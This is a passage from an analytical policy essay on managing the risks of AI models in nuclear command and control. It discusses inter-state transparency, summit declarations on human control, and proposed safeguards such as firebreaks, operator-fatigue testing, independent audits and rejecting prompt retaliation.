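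A state could disclose more than it usually does without helping anyone fool its models. It could say which tasks it bars models from, which officer may reject an estimate, and how often staff practise without the model. It could also invite foreign observers to an exercise in which staff switch the model off. The observers would see that the staff can manage without it, though not that they would do so in a crisis. With a hotline, if state A's model indicates that state B's launchers have moved, A's leader can ask B about them without either side having to explain its software.

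Governments have shown little interest in going further. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear-armed states to make their military officials report regularly on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) complains that these states have not held sustained talks even on how each would put human control into practice. According to Saltini, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan backed a text on human control of nuclear decisions at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, but China declined to sign. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the next summit, in February 2026. Gupta counts 35 countries that did, compared with about 60 at each earlier summit.

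Opposition also comes from states without nuclear weapons. Saltini, citing confidential US government sources, reports that Washington dropped a clause on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration because some non-nuclear states feared it would make the weapons seem legitimate.

### Measures that apply to any supplier

Several proposals would reduce a model's risks regardless of who built it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is the fullest plan for doing this within one government. Some of the other proposals exist only in outline, so the tests in the last column are suggestions.

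| Measure | Who proposes it or something close | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models out of named functions | Saltini; Wehsener and colleagues | No output reaches the function indirectly, such as through a summary |
| Separating model output from warning channels | Kimball; Wehsener and colleagues | A false estimate planted in an exercise never appears as a sensor warning |
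| Competing models and human teams | Wehsener and colleagues | The competitors make different mistakes |
| Testing the configured system | Federation of American Scientists | Tired operators still catch enough errors |
| Risk assessment before adoption | Federation of American Scientists; Saltini | It can stop a project that senior officers want |
| Independent audits | Kimball | Auditors can see the logs and report what they find |
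| Regular reports between states | Kimball | Rivals can check at least part of each report |

A ban on models in a particular function has to specify the use as well as the software. A technical specialist in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise distinguished between a program that suggests ideas for people to check and one whose predictions people treat as already confirmed. The same program could be used either way, and the technical participants generally thought the first use more defensible. Participants also had few objections to a hypothetical program for reducing casualties, but many objections to one that rated the risk of escalation.

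Saltini would set the limits according to the model's weaknesses, its role, and how much human control and backup surround it. No AI failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. This principle is sensible but hard to apply because, as she acknowledges, a fault in an ordinary intelligence system can also influence a nuclear decision.

Few writers directly discuss separating model output from warning channels, but two ideas come close. Kimball wants automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. Wehsener and colleagues list a rule that a person should brief leaders on some AI outputs. A software firebreak that stops a program from sending an order can't stop an adviser from repeating an estimate on the telephone. Separation therefore also needs labels that people can't easily lose, such as a different screen and a different form for anything a model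 has inferred.

Competition between a model and a human team helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose testers plant 100 deceptions and each side misses 10. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about one of the same deceptions. If they both miss the same eight, they are probably relying on the same evidence or habits, and the second opinion is worth much less than it seems.

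The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, a policy memo, covers testing in more detail. It asks STRATCOM, the Pentagon's offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration to write a common framework for AI in warhead maintenance and command systems. The framework would include three kinds of test. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up, using data like those it will handle in service. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system in known ways to see how the model and its operators respond.

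The test with tired operators is the most valuable, because a model's error rate alone doesn't show how many errors reach a leader. Suppose a model makes five serious mistakes in every 1,000 assessments. Rested officers catch 90 per cent of them, so one gets through in every 2,000. At four in the morning, with ten minutes to decide, the same officers catch 60 per cent, so one gets through in every 500. The ministry should judge the system by the second figure. These tests still can't cover preparations for a real nuclear attack.

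The plan's weakness is that STRATCOM would help write the framework, run it with the Pentagon's AI office, and then use the systems that passed. The memo would give DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal and has no members who specialise in AI. Alternatively, they could join a subcommittee, which the council can create without a change in the law. Either step would add expertise, but all of these bodies belong to the government that wants the system. If the assessment never delays or changes a project, outsiders will have good reason to suspect that it is a formality.

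Kimball's independent audits could supply the missing outside check, though he doesn't say who would carry them out. The auditors would need clearance to read secret logs and a budget the ministry can't cut. In a democracy, they could report to a legislative committee. A domestic audit wouldn't reassure a rival much, since the rival would doubt the auditors too, but it could find an officer who has approved every one of 500 outputs.

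Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. If a state doesn't plan to fire before incoming warheads land, a false warning does less damage, whether it comes from a national model, a foreign one or a tired officer. The delay gives people time to discover errors on rare events, which national control does not address. States with vulnerable forces are less likely to accept this than any other measure, because their leaders fear that waiting would leave them nothing to retaliate with.
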